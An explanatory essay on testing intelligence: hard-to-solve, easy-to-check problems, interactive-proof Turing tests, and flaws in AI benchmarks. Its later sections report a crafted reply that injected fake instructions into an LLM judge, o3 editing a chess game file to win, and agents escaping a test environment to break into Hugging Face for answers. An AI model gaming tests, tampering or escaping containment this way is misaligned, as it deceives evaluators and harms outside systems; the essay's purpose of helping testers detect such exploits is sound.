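Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a mouse searching a grid that contains no cheese. Every way of moving is then equally good, so searching looks the same as wandering. MacDermott's measure gives this mouse a score of zero, which Rajcic and Søgaard consider misleading because zero is also the highest score available. A simpler reading is that the experiment gives no evidence either way, as with Scheffler's cat. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't show that the goal is absent.

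Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't settle the question either. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given only the finished weights could not identify which task a network had learned. This is weaker evidence against the maps in GPT-OSS-20B, because Arghal's team examined the activity of a single model while it ran. Even if different networks store the same skill in different ways, researchers could still learn how one of them does it.

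The argument about detail is correct, and it rules out any claim to have found a system's one true goal. It is a much weaker objection to a test with a stated objective. Someone who thinks GPT-OSS-20B wants keys and someone who thinks it wants to reach the goal square both expect it to collect the key when there is a locked door. They expect different things when the door is gone, but both would count the same 17 runs in 100. Observers choose the objective, the baseline and the changes, but the system's behaviour then determines the result. Rajcic and Søgaard allow for this kind of use. They ask researchers to state their assumptions and apply the measures only where those assumptions are suitable, and they don't regard the measures as fundamentally misguided.

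The philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo, in *Intelligent Behaviour* (2022), also defines intelligence by what a system does, without specifying a mechanism. He looks for behaviour that serves goals and adjusts flexibly to circumstances across a broad range of situations. He doubts that all such behaviour requires internal representations of the surroundings. On this view, the map inside GPT-OSS-20B would help explain how the model finds its way, but a system without a map could still behave intelligently.

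Coelho Mollo also requires breadth, which a single wall can't test. Romeo can get past a wall, but he can also bribe a servant, send a letter or wait for dark. A thermostat that kept a room at 20 degrees in any weather, and learned to work with a cooler, would be strongly goal-directed but have very little intelligence.

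## Setting questions that are hard to answer and easy to check

Anyone can see whether Romeo has got past the wall, but the answer to an intellectual question can be hard to judge. Testers who ask only questions they can already answer will learn little about a subject with greater ability than their own. Testers can avoid this problem by asking questions with a large *generator–verifier gap*, which means that the answers are much harder to find than to check.

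Suppose the task is to find a factor of 9797. If someone answers 97, one division confirms it, since 97 × 101 = 9797. Someone who tries the prime numbers in order has to go through all 25 primes below 100 to reach 97, the last of them. If the number is instead the product of two 300-digit primes, checking an answer by multiplying them with the school method takes about 90,000 single-digit multiplications, which a computer does in a fraction of a second, but there are about 10^297 primes to try.

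The gap between the difficulty of answering and the difficulty of checking is much smaller for a maze. To check a route, the tester follows it and sees whether it runs into a wall. But a program with a map can find a route by searching down every corridor and visiting each junction only once, so even a maze with 32,000 routes is easy for it.

Escaping from a mapped maze and factoring a number both belong to the class NP, if factoring is put as a yes-or-no question: does this number have a factor, other than 1, below some limit? NP contains every yes-or-no problem for which a "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time limited by a fixed power of the question's length. The class P contains the problems that a computer can also solve quickly. The maze problem is in P, but nobody has published a quick method for factoring on ordinary computers. Nobody knows whether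 P and NP are the same class.

According to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann in 1956 that a machine could take over all of mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions if it could find a proof of length *n* in about *n* or *n*² steps.

For a problem to be in NP, only its "yes" answers need evidence that can be checked quickly. Anyone with a ruler can check that a soap film joins six pegs with a total length of 5, but nobody knows a quick general way to check that no shorter network exists. A tester should therefore ask for a network no longer than a stated length rather than the shortest one.

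### Smith's problem generator and solution checker

In *Mathematical definition of “intelligence” (abbreviated version)*, the mathematician Warren Smith (2006) builds a general intelligence test from questions of this kind. A *problem generator*, a program that uses random numbers, produces an endless series of problems. It can attach secret data to each problem. For example, it might encipher a message, give the enciphered version to the *entity under test* and keep the original. A *solution checker* reads the problem, the secret data and the entity's answer, and gives a score of zero or more. Both programs have to run quickly.

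The entity doesn't know how the generator works, so it has to discover any patterns in the problems. It can submit any number of trial answers, but only its last answer before the next problem counts. Its cumulative score is the sum of the scores for these last answers up to a given time, and the entity with the higher cumulative score is the more intelligent on that test.

Smith looks at an entity's long-run score because people learn. Human babies are less competent than most newborn animals, and adults are at first much worse than birds at remembering where seeds are hidden, but with effort adults can overtake the birds.

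This test is weak when there are few possible answers, because wrong answers only take up time and a system can try them all. If the problem is to find a four-digit code and the checker handles a thousand answers a second, trying every code takes at most ten seconds.

Smith insists on quick checking because a tester must be able to justify the scores to a sceptic. A sceptic can confirm that 97 is a factor of 9797 by doing the division, but can dispute any judge's opinion of a machine's poem. Without a quick check, the tester may also be unable to produce scores at all.

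This still leaves room for very hard questions. One of Smith's examples is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, in less than 200 pages. The page limit also limits the work of checking. No human could answer this question in 2006, and AI did not prove the hypothesis until November 2026. Smith also suggests asking for a physical theory that explains a given set of measurements, or for a computer program with a proof that it works.

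He argues that an entity able to answer every question in NP would clearly be intelligent even if it could do nothing else, because it would outdo every human mathematician, physicist and programmer. That seems right, but answering a single question in NP doesn't necessarily show intelligence. Finding a factor of 9797 is one such question, and a very simple program can answer it.

### Coin tosses and the program that tries everything

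Two of Smith's theorems show how a test with perfectly clear scores can still fail to measure intelligence. In the first, round *N* of the test asks for a string of *N* zeros and ones. The tester then tosses a coin *N* times and gives one point if every toss matches. Any entity has a 1 in 2 chance of the point in the first round, 1 in 4 in the second and 1 in 8 in the third. Even if the test goes on for ever, the expected total is only

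1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1

although the maximum possible total is infinite. No entity can do well on this test, however intelligent it is.

A match in round 30 has an optimisation power of 30 bits, but a genius is no more likely to get one than a program that always answers with zeros, so the likelihood ratio is one and success reflects only luck.

The second theorem is about a program that tries all other programs. In each round it adds another program to its collection, runs the whole collection on the earlier problems and answers the new problem with whichever program has done best so far. It spends half its time on this search and half on running the current best program. Any competitor is itself a program, so the search eventually reaches that competitor or something at least as good. Smith proves that the searcher's expected score eventually matches any quick competitor's on every test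 of this kind, while using at most a constant factor more computing time.

The searcher is short enough for a programmer to write out, and it contains no understanding of any problem, but it is very slow. If a competitor's program is 100 bits long, about twelve characters of text, there are 1.3 × 10^30 programs of that length. Trying them all at a billion a second would take 40 trillion years, and each extra bit doubles the time.

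This supports Legg and Hutter's warning about systems with unlimited time, which several definitions of intelligence take into account. Omohundro's *What is intelligence?* (2011) defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems using limited resources, because unlimited computation makes many of the tasks easy. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* quotes a similar definition from Ray Kurzweil, and another from Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum that requires quickly finding an adequate solution in what looks like an immense search space.

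A tester therefore has to limit both time and computation so that blind search is very unlikely to succeed but a good method still has enough of both. Suppose the problem is to factor the product of two random 20-digit primes. There are about 2.2 × 10^18 primes below 10^20, and a computer that tries a billion a second would need 70 years to try them all. If it has only one hour, trying 20-digit primes at random has about 4 chances in a million of success. Modern factoring programs, which use the arithmetic of the number to narrow the search, finish in seconds on a laptop. The tester also has to limit the number of computers, since a thousand that each try a billion primes a second could get through the whole list in under a month.

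### A puzzle that Bitcoin miners solve blindly

An objective can be useless even with a large gap and a time limit, as the puzzle that Bitcoin relies on shows. A *hash function* turns any text into a number of fixed length. Bitcoin's, SHA-256, produces 256 bits that look random, and changing one letter of the text changes about half of them.

Suppose a tester chooses the word "maze" and asks for a number that, when added to the end of the word, produces a hash starting with 20 zero bits. Each candidate has a 1 in 2^20 chance of working, so finding an answer takes 1,048,576 tries on average, but checking it takes only one hash calculation. The tester states this short, precise objective in advance, and a random guess almost never meets it.

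A program of a few lines can still pass by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on. At a million tries a second, it needs about one second on average. The answer would score 20 bits as a single guess, but correcting for the number of tries removes all 20.

Asking for more zeros doesn't make the test better at detecting intelligence. With 40 zeros, the same program needs about 1.1 trillion tries, which takes 13 days at the same speed. The first Bitcoin block, in January 2009, needed a hash with at least 32 leading zeros, and the number that worked was 2,083,236,893. By 2025, miners were making something like 5 × 10^23 tries for each block and still finding a block about every ten minutes. The number of tries reflects how much hardware and electricity they had bought.

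Strictly limiting the number of tries doesn't fix the puzzle either. With 1,000 tries, blind search passes about once in 1,049 tests, and even a brilliant cryptographer would do no better by any published method, because the function's designers tried to leave no pattern to use. A pass would mean either luck or the discovery of a serious flaw in the function, so for nearly all subjects the puzzle works like the coin-toss test.

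A good objective needs a pattern that a solver can find and that blind search can't use. Even a small problem like factoring 9797 has one. The number is 97 written twice, so it equals 97 × 100 + 97, or 97 × 101, and anyone who notices this can factor it without trial division.

A better-known example uses a chessboard with two opposite corner squares removed. The task is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, or to prove that this is impossible. A program that tries arrangements one by one has a vast number to go through, and that number grows exponentially with the size of the board. But opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and only 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes can't cover the board. The same argument works for a board with a thousand squares on each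 side, and a reader can check it in a minute. This puzzle is now too famous to make a good test, but a new one with an equally well hidden argument would make a good one.

### The chance of typing a proof at random

Formal proofs come closer than most answers to being hard to find and easy to check. In a proof language such as Lean, mathematicians write every step so precisely that a computer can check it. Suppose a monkey types on a 64-character keyboard, with each keystroke independent and every character equally likely. The chance of typing one particular text of *L* characters is 1 in 64^*L*, which is 6 bits per character.

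In November 2026, Anthropic released a 70-page paper by its AI, Claude, proving that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. According to ifeng, the paper came with 73,000 lines of Lean. At an assumed 40 characters a line, that is about 2.9 million characters. The monkey doesn't have to type this exact text, because names, spacing and the order of many steps can vary. Suppose, generously, that this freedom accounts for five of the six bits in every character. The chance of typing a valid proof of that length is then about 1 in 2^2,920,000, or 1 in 10^879,000. Even 10^150 tries, Dembski's limit for the whole universe, would reduce the exponent of 10 by only 150.

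The estimate also assumes that there isn't a much shorter proof, which the monkey would be more likely to produce. But its chance of producing even a proof a tenth as long would be only about 1 in 10^88,000.

An easy theorem can be proved by accident. Lean can prove that 2 + 2 = 4 by calculation, and the whole proof is the three letters "rfl". A monkey has a 1 in 262,144 chance of typing them, and a computer could try every three-character text. When testing for intelligence, the choice of statement to prove therefore matters much more than the validity of the proof.

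Random typing is an easy baseline for a solver to beat, because even a program that searches blindly can limit itself to legal steps. If there are ten legal steps at every point and the proof needs twelve, the program has a trillion sequences to try, which a computer can do. If the proof needs a hundred steps, there are 10^100 sequences, so the program must have some way of choosing among them.

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement means what its author intended. A missing condition or an odd definition could turn a hard problem into an easy one, so a person still has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. That is usually much less work than checking the proof. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, made this comparison for another AI result of 2026 and found that the Lean version correctly stated a slightly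 weaker form of the theorem in the paper.

### The Turing test as an interactive proof

Smith rejected the Turing test because it is slow, needs human judges and gives no numerical score. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber thought the conversation itself could still provide something close to a proof. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) tries to answer the philosopher Ned Block's version of the lookup-table objection. Block imagined a machine that stores the replies a fictional Aunt Bertha would give at every point in every possible conversation of up to an hour.

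Shieber agrees that such a machine is logically possible. His answer borrows from *interactive proofs*, in which a judge tests a claim by asking random questions and accepts a small, known risk of error.

A judge can sometimes check a claim without being able to work out the answer. Suppose a subject claims that two large networks of dots and lines are different, and not the same network drawn in two ways. The judge has no practical way to compare them directly, but can secretly pick one of the two at random, shuffle its dots and ask which network it came from. If the networks differ, a sufficiently capable subject can always tell. If they are the same, the subject can only guess, and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row.

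Shieber applies the same reasoning to conversation. If a subject can respond sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations, the probability that it does so in at least 75 of 100 randomly chosen ones is less than *e*^(−100/16), or about 1 in 500. That bound is cautious, and the exact probability is at most about 1 in 3.5 million. The probability shrinks exponentially as the number of conversations grows, so monkeys typing at random are very unlikely to pass.

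To rule out Aunt Bertha, Shieber calculates how long a conversation has to be before no table could hold enough replies. He divides the observable universe into the smallest volumes that physics seems to allow, assumes each holds one bit, and rounds the total up to 10^200 bits. English has about one bit of unpredictability per character, so the number of likely texts doubles with each character. After about 670 characters, or 140 words, that number exceeds the number of bits the universe could store. People speak about 200 words a minute, so less than a minute of conversation is enough. A stricter physical limit of about 10^120 bits reduces this to some 80 words, or 24 seconds. Even if the universe could hold 10^1,200 bits, about 800 words would be enough.

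Both steps require the judge to choose questions at random. A transcript of one short conversation takes very little storage, but a table that could continue any conversation the judge might have started would be impossibly large. If the judge keeps to a few familiar topics, a modest table could cover them, and the test would no longer rule out a machine that only looks up its answers.

A transcript proves much less to an outsider than the test proves to the judge, because the outsider can't tell whether the judge chose the questions freely or arranged them with the machine's makers. Block's example of Jones shows another way to cheat. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, and so plays brilliantly without knowing anything about chess. The tester has to make sure the subject isn't passing the questions to somebody else.

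Shieber's argument rules out random typing and complete memorisation, but he doesn't claim it shows that everything that passes is intelligent. A program can be far smaller than Aunt Bertha's table and still lack whatever else a philosopher might require. Block's machine is still a useful warning for written exams, where the questions are often few enough to memorise.

### What the refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

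Testers who choose a problem because it is much harder to solve than to check usually rely on a belief that nobody can solve it quickly. In October 2026, AI overturned one of the best-known beliefs of this kind, about a logic problem called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula has variables that can each be true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve three of them, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The problem is to decide whether some choice of values meets every condition.

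Checking a proposed choice takes one pass through the list, but *n* variables have 2^*n* possible choices, or about 1.3 × 10^30 for a hundred variables. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 method whose running time still grows exponentially, but in proportion to 1.618^*n*, which reduces the figure to about 8 × 10^20.

In 1999 the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that it always would be. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on a blog he shares with Bill Gasarch, that OpenAI's AI found a method with an exponent of roughly

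*n* × log log *n* ÷ √(log *n*)

For large enough *n*, this is smaller than any fixed fraction of *n*, so the hypothesis is false. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). According to the paper's provenance statement, an internal Claude model found the core method on October 16 without human input.

The exponent falls behind *n* extremely slowly. If we ignore the constants and take logarithms to base 2, it is still 0.97*n* for a million variables, while the exponent of the 1985 method is 0.69*n*. The new method would overtake the old one at about 10^26 variables. The real figure is much larger. Szeider calculated from the paper's own settings that even the faster version of the new method tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store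 such a formula.

The refutation therefore doesn't make it easier to solve any puzzle that a tester could set. It also leaves P versus NP open, because the new method's running time still grows far faster than any fixed power of *n*. Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Translating that problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears. Hash puzzles have the same difficulty, because a formula that describes SHA-256 has thousands of variables even when the solver is looking for only a 32-bit number.

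After the refutation, a tester should give less weight to the claim that no fast method exists for a whole family of problems. Computer scientists had used the hypothesis to derive lower limits on the time needed to solve many other problems, such as finding a large group of people who all know one another in a network of acquaintances. Those limits may still be correct, but the argument for them no longer holds.

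Gasarch had drafted a note two years earlier on why he believed this hypothesis and two others, and he published it in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) after all three had been disproved. One reason he gave was that many people had looked for faster methods without finding any, though he acknowledged that this was not mathematical evidence. One of the other two hypotheses concerned finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of *n* numbers. Computer scientists thought that the time had to grow essentially as *n*², but Anthropic found a method that takes about *n*^1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, the difference in exponents saves about 1 percent of the time, before any extra overhead.

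Some kinds of hardness now have a proof behind them. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes the November proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI that VP and VNP differ. They concern the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. Its formula looks almost the same as that of the determinant, which is quick to calculate, but has no minus signs. The new results show that any calculation of the permanent built only from additions and multiplications needs more steps than any fixed power of the table's size. (They exclude certain number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0, where the permanent and the determinant are the same.)

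Such a proof covers only the methods it specifies. For example, the leading programs for logic problems use a technique called CDCL, which learns a new condition from each dead end. Researchers have proved that the basic form of reasoning behind CDCL needs exponentially many steps to show that dominoes can't cover the chessboard with missing corners, yet a child can follow the argument about colours.

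CDCL works extremely well on many practical problems, though, and Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new 3-SAT method will never beat it. A laptop may solve a formula in less than a second even if the formula belongs to a family that is hard in the worst case. To measure how hard a test's puzzles are, the tester should run the best available programs on those puzzles, with the same limits on time and computation as the subject, and repeat this when better programs appear.

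## Guesses, shortcuts and idle agents in tests of AI systems

Running the best available programs on a test's puzzles shows how hard the puzzles are. Running the worst ones, such as a program that answers at random or does nothing, is just as useful, because if one of those scores well, a good score from a real AI system means little. People who build *benchmarks*, the fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems, have often skipped this step.

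### Lucky guesses

A test's *guess rate* is the share of its questions that a system can answer correctly without solving them. If every question has four options, random choice gives a guess rate of 25 percent. Suppose a model can solve a share *k* of the questions and picks at random on the rest. Its expected score *s* is

*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4

Rearranging this gives

*k* = (4*s* − 1)/3

so a score of 70 percent means that the model solved about 60 percent of the questions. For any other guess rate *g*, the correction is *k* = (*s* − *g*)/(1 − *g*).

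| Format | Guess rate | Share solved if the score is 70% | Share solved if the score is 30% | Chance of at least 5 out of 10 by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 25% | 60% | 7% | 7.8% |
| Ten options | 10% | 67% | 22% | 0.16% |
| Open answer | near 0 | 70% | 30% | near 0 |

The last column matters because the correction removes only the average effect of luck. On a ten-question test with four options per question, about one random guesser in 13 gets at least half the answers right, compared with about one in 600 when each question has ten options.

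The correction also assumes that a model either can identify the answer or guesses at random from all the options. A model that can rule out two of the four options on every question, but can't choose between the other two, will score 50 percent. The formula turns this into 33 percent, although the model can't fully solve any of the questions. That may be fair if the model used knowledge of the subject to rule the options out, but not if the wrong options were just shorter than the right one. The tester can check this by showing a model the options without the questions. If it still scores 40 percent, 40 percent is a better guess rate than 25. For the same reason, ten options are better than four only if the additional six are believable.

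### Answers too long to guess

Solvers can sometimes guess the answer even when a question isn't multiple choice, because the answer to many mathematical questions is a small number such as 0, 1 or 2. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of several hundred research-level problems, has a rule against guessable answers, called "guessproofness". As a rule of thumb, a solver should have at most a 1 percent chance of guessing the answer without doing most of the mathematical work.

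*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), which includes an account of writing problems for the benchmark, describes a stricter requirement. The answer had to be one exact number of about 20 digits or more, however abstract the question. A random 20-digit number has a 1 in 9 × 10^19 chance of being correct, and a computer can mark the answer without anyone reading a proof. A low chance of guessing correctly also makes low scores informative. Models solved about 2 percent of the problems when the benchmark began and between 10 and 25 percent within months. On a four-option test, guessing would have made that early progress very hard to see.

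A long answer does not guarantee sound reasoning, though. Suppose you mark points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, placing the points so that no three lines cross at the same place inside. One, two, three, four and five points divide the circle into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. A solver who assumes that the number always doubles will get the right answer for five points by a wrong method. Six points give 31 regions, not 32. For 70 points, doubling gives a 21-digit number, but the correct answer is 919,311. The question writer therefore has to choose a case where the tempting wrong methods give wrong answers.

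*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls guessproofness and long answers only partial defences, because the marker still doesn't check how the model reached its answer. It quotes Nguyen and colleagues, who compared language models' answers with their written reasoning and found that the models "often arrive at correct answers through incorrect reasoning". The written reasoning may differ from whatever produced the answer, so a bad explanation doesn't prove that the model was lucky. Still, the finding means that a correct answer alone is weak evidence of understanding.

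The obvious remedy is to ask for the proof, but proofs take a lot of work to mark. The First Proof project gives models ten problems at a time, far fewer than FrontierMath, because people have to check the proofs. According to *First Proof* (2026), the IMProofBench benchmark marks some subquestions automatically but still needs experts to check each complete proof. A formal proof in Lean avoids most of this work if somebody has stated the theorem correctly.

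### Passing by doing nothing

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer service for an airline or a shop. A language model plays the customer. The agent can look up and change records, and has to follow the company's rules. At the end, a program compares the database with the one a correct response would have left. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged.

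An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an idle agent passed 38 percent of the airline tasks and 6 percent of the shop tasks. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed only 35 percent of the airline tasks.

The GPT-4o agent may still have been useful. Suppose 38 tasks out of 100 are impossible, and an agent completes 31 of the other 62 but correctly refuses only four of the impossible ones. It also scores 35 percent, yet it can do many things that the idle agent can't. Testers should report results for possible and impossible tasks separately.

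Repeating the test makes the idle agent look better by comparison. Yao and colleagues introduced a reliability measure, pass^*k*, which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at a task. GPT-4o's pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25 percent. The idle agent behaves the same way every time, so its airline score stays at 38 percent for any number of attempts.

One remedy is to pair each impossible request with a possible one that looks almost the same. The agent passes the pair only if it changes the refundable ticket and leaves the non-refundable one alone. An idle agent fails every pair, and so does an agent that makes every change the customer asks for.

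An agent could also pass another 2 percent of the airline tasks by printing the whole database, because the checker only looked for certain words somewhere in the reply. Zhu and colleagues recommend designing tasks so that listing every possible answer doesn't work. A simple way is to accept one answer and mark anything longer as wrong.

Tests of computer programs have a similar weakness. ReLU, a common function in AI software, returns a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. A program that always returns zero will pass if the tester tries only negative numbers. Zhu and colleagues found a less obvious version of this fault in KernelBench, which tests whether AI systems can write correct and fast programs for graphics chips. Its checker varied the numbers it gave each program but not the size or arrangement of the tables that held them. As a result, the benchmark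 overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. Testers can avoid this fault by choosing inputs on which a wrong program would give a different result from a correct one.

### A constant answer that impressed the judges

Many benchmarks test writing or advice, which no simple program can mark, so their designers use another language model as the judge. In AlpacaEval 2.0, the judge picks the better of two answers to an instruction, one of them from a reference model. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) entered a "null model" that gave the same reply to all 805 instructions.

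The team first tried replies that contained only self-praise, such as claims to be accurate and complete, and these won less than 1 percent of the comparisons. The team then wrote a reply that imitated the format of the text given to the judge. It contained an instruction to ignore the earlier answers, then a false instruction to output nothing, followed by two empty answers. The judge, a version of GPT-4, treated the empty answers as the real ones. Because they were identical, it tended to pick the first, and the team had arranged the labels so that this choice favoured the null model.

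This reply won 76.8 percent of comparisons after an adjustment for answer length. The team raised the figure to 86.5 percent by repeatedly making random changes to text at the start of the reply and keeping the ones that helped. The best verified result from a real model at the time was 57.5 percent. The null model also scored 9.55 out of 10 on another benchmark, MT-Bench, where the best real model scored 8.96.

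The null model has no ability, so all the skill belongs to the people who wrote its reply. In the terms of the Game of Life discussion, this is outer intelligence without inner intelligence. Testers can also use the experiment to check a judge with little effort, by entering a constant reply designed to mislead it. They shouldn't trust the judge's ratings of real models until that reply scores close to zero.

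### Environments where random play earns nothing

In 2010, the computer scientists Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed building the correction for chance into the test. They were designing an intelligence test in which any kind of agent could earn rewards for its actions. If every reward is positive, an agent can collect a high total just by playing for a long time. For example, a chimpanzee that picks one of three buttons at random and gets a banana for the right one will have about 100 bananas after 300 rounds, while one that plays perfectly for 90 rounds will have only 90.

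They therefore let rewards range from −1 to 1 and required each environment to be *balanced*, meaning that an agent acting at random has an expected reward of zero. In their example, a robot has three buttons, one for each of three cells. In each round, a white ball appears in one cell and a black ball in another. Pressing the white ball's button earns a point, pressing the black ball's loses a point, and pressing the third does nothing. A robot that presses at random is equally likely to choose either ball, so it averages zero, while one that always chooses the white ball averages 1.

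A four-option exam is balanced in the same way if a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses a third of a point. The average mark per question is then *s* − (1 − *s*)/3, which equals (4*s* − 1)/3, the same correction as before.

A test balanced against random play can still reward a mindless strategy. In the robot example, only four of the six possible arrangements of the balls occur, each equally often. The white ball is in the first cell in two of them, and the black ball is never there. A robot that always presses the first button therefore averages half a point per round without looking at the balls. Always pressing either of the other buttons loses an average of a quarter of a point per round, so the three constant strategies together average zero. Using all six arrangements equally often would make each constant strategy average zero.

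An agent that can choose when to stop can also raise its average score by pressing buttons quickly and at random until it is ahead, then stopping. If each press wins or loses a point with equal probability, and the agent stops the first time its total is positive, its expected average is π/2 − 1, or about 0.57 points per press, with unlimited time. To prevent this, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe count only part of the record of an agent that stops early. If its last action came a tenth of the way through the allotted time, only the first tenth of its actions count. Under this rule, an agent that stops after one lucky press gets no credit for it.

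### A student program with an almost average IQ

Random and constant strategies contain no knowledge of the task, but a program can contain a little knowledge that happens to fit the test. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes one with about 960 lines of code. The program looked for words such as "number" and "sequence" to identify the type of question. It then tried a few common patterns, such as adding or multiplying by the same number each time. For questions about missing parts of words, it searched a word list.

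Sanghi and Dowe's program averaged 96 on twelve IQ tests, where the average person scores about 100. People had to retype most of the questions in a form it could read. When the program couldn't take a question, such as one with pictures, Sanghi and Dowe gave it 1/*n* of a mark for a choice of *n* options. Random guessing would earn the same on average, so part of the program's score was credit for questions it never attempted.

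Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) report in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* that the program was a third-year student's project and took a quarter of a semester. They concluded that its success was evidence against using IQ tests on machines, not evidence that the program was intelligent. An IQ test samples a few abilities that tend to go together in people. Someone who is good at number series can usually also follow a conversation or plan a journey. Nobody can assume this about a machine, because its programmer may have given it only the ability to solve number series.

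The program averaged 105.5 on eight tests by Hans Eysenck, but scored 59 and 60 on two others that relied more on language or general knowledge. A tester who used only Eysenck's tests would have judged its intelligence slightly above average.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that choosing questions current programs fail produces a CAPTCHA, the kind of test websites use to keep out automated visitors. It tells people from present-day machines, and somebody has to replace it whenever the machines improve. The two researchers would prefer questions whose difficulty has a mathematical definition, but that isn't enough either. The student program did slightly better than people on an earlier test of this kind, made up of letter series, because the test covered only one sort of problem. A better defence is to test many unrelated abilities and include kinds of question the programmer has not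 seen.

### Questions the model has already seen

Modern language models learn from a large part of the public internet, which includes many test questions and their answers. This is *contamination*, and its effect on a score resembles that of guessing. If a model has memorised the answers to a share *c* of the questions and can solve a share *k* of the rest, its expected score is

*s* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*k*

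A model that can solve 40 percent of new questions but has memorised 30 percent of a test will score 58 percent on it. If the tester knew the memorised share, they could correct for it in the same way as for guessing. Usually they don't, because developers seldom publish all their training material and reworded copies of a question are hard to find. The only reliable solution is to use questions that the model can't have seen.

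Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's test never gives an agent the same environment twice, so that the agent can't rely on memory. Designers of mathematical benchmarks either keep their questions private, as with FrontierMath and IMProofBench, or replace them regularly. RealMath takes its questions from research papers, publishes them and plans to refresh them from time to time. (A problem that nobody has solved is safer still, because its answer can't be in the training material.)

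Privacy depends on who has access. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025), had nearly all the problems and solutions, while Epoch AI held back 50 problems for independent evaluation. This became public after OpenAI had reported a strong result for its model o3. The two organisations said that a verbal agreement prohibited OpenAI from training on the problems. Outsiders can't check this, though it may well be true, so results on the 50 problems that OpenAI didn't have are better evidence than results on all the others.

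### Many tries at one question

A test that gives a model several tries at a question and counts any success measures something different from a test that allows one try. As in blind search, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the chance of success on each try. If *p* is 2 percent, this chance is 18 percent after ten tries and 87 percent after a hundred. A benchmark report should therefore give the number of tries next to the result.

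A model that succeeds half the time has a 99.6 percent chance of at least one success in eight tries, but only a 0.4 percent chance of succeeding in all eight, which is what Yao's measure of reliability captures. The first figure is relevant to someone looking for a single proof, and the second to an airline that wants every customer to get correct service.

The formula applies to one question at a time. If a model solves 2 percent of a benchmark on the first try, it might have a 2 percent chance on every question, in which case a hundred tries at each would bring its score to 87 percent. Or it might always solve the same 2 questions out of 100 and never the others, in which case its score would stay at 2 percent. Both models have the same first-try score, so a tester who wants to know how a model does with repeated tries has to run them.

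The chance of guessing correctly also grows with the number of tries. On a four-option question, eight random guesses include the right answer 90 percent of the time. For a 20-digit answer, even a million guesses have only about a 1 in 90 trillion chance. Many tries are therefore acceptable when the answer is practically impossible to guess and a reliable checker can pick out the correct one. Without such a checker, a person has to find the correct answer, and part of the success belongs to that person.

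### Cheating takes ability

An idle agent that passes an impossible task does so by accident. An agent that finds and copies the answer key is cheating, which means pursuing the score by a route the tester did not intend. Researchers also call this *reward hacking*. Accidental passes and cheating both make the score misleading, but cheating often takes considerable skill.

*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Palisade told language models to win a game against Stockfish, a chess program they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 never won fairly, but it tampered with the game in 88 percent of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the positions of the pieces.

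If tampering produces a win in 88 percent of games, even a player who always wins fairly would win only about 1.14 times as often, so a win is almost no evidence of skill at chess. It is much better evidence that o3 can find a file and work out how to change it. A tester who wants to measure that skill should make it the stated objective of a new test.

In a more serious case in July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The break-in demonstrated hacking ability, but an answer copied from Hugging Face would not have been evidence that the agents could solve the question themselves.

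It can be hard to tell cheating from an accident by the score. KernelBench, for example, left the correct answers in the graphics chip's memory. A program that read beyond its own part of that memory could pick them up, either by mistake or on purpose. The tester should clear the memory in either case. To learn which it was, the tester could move the answers and see whether the AI system writes a program that finds them again.

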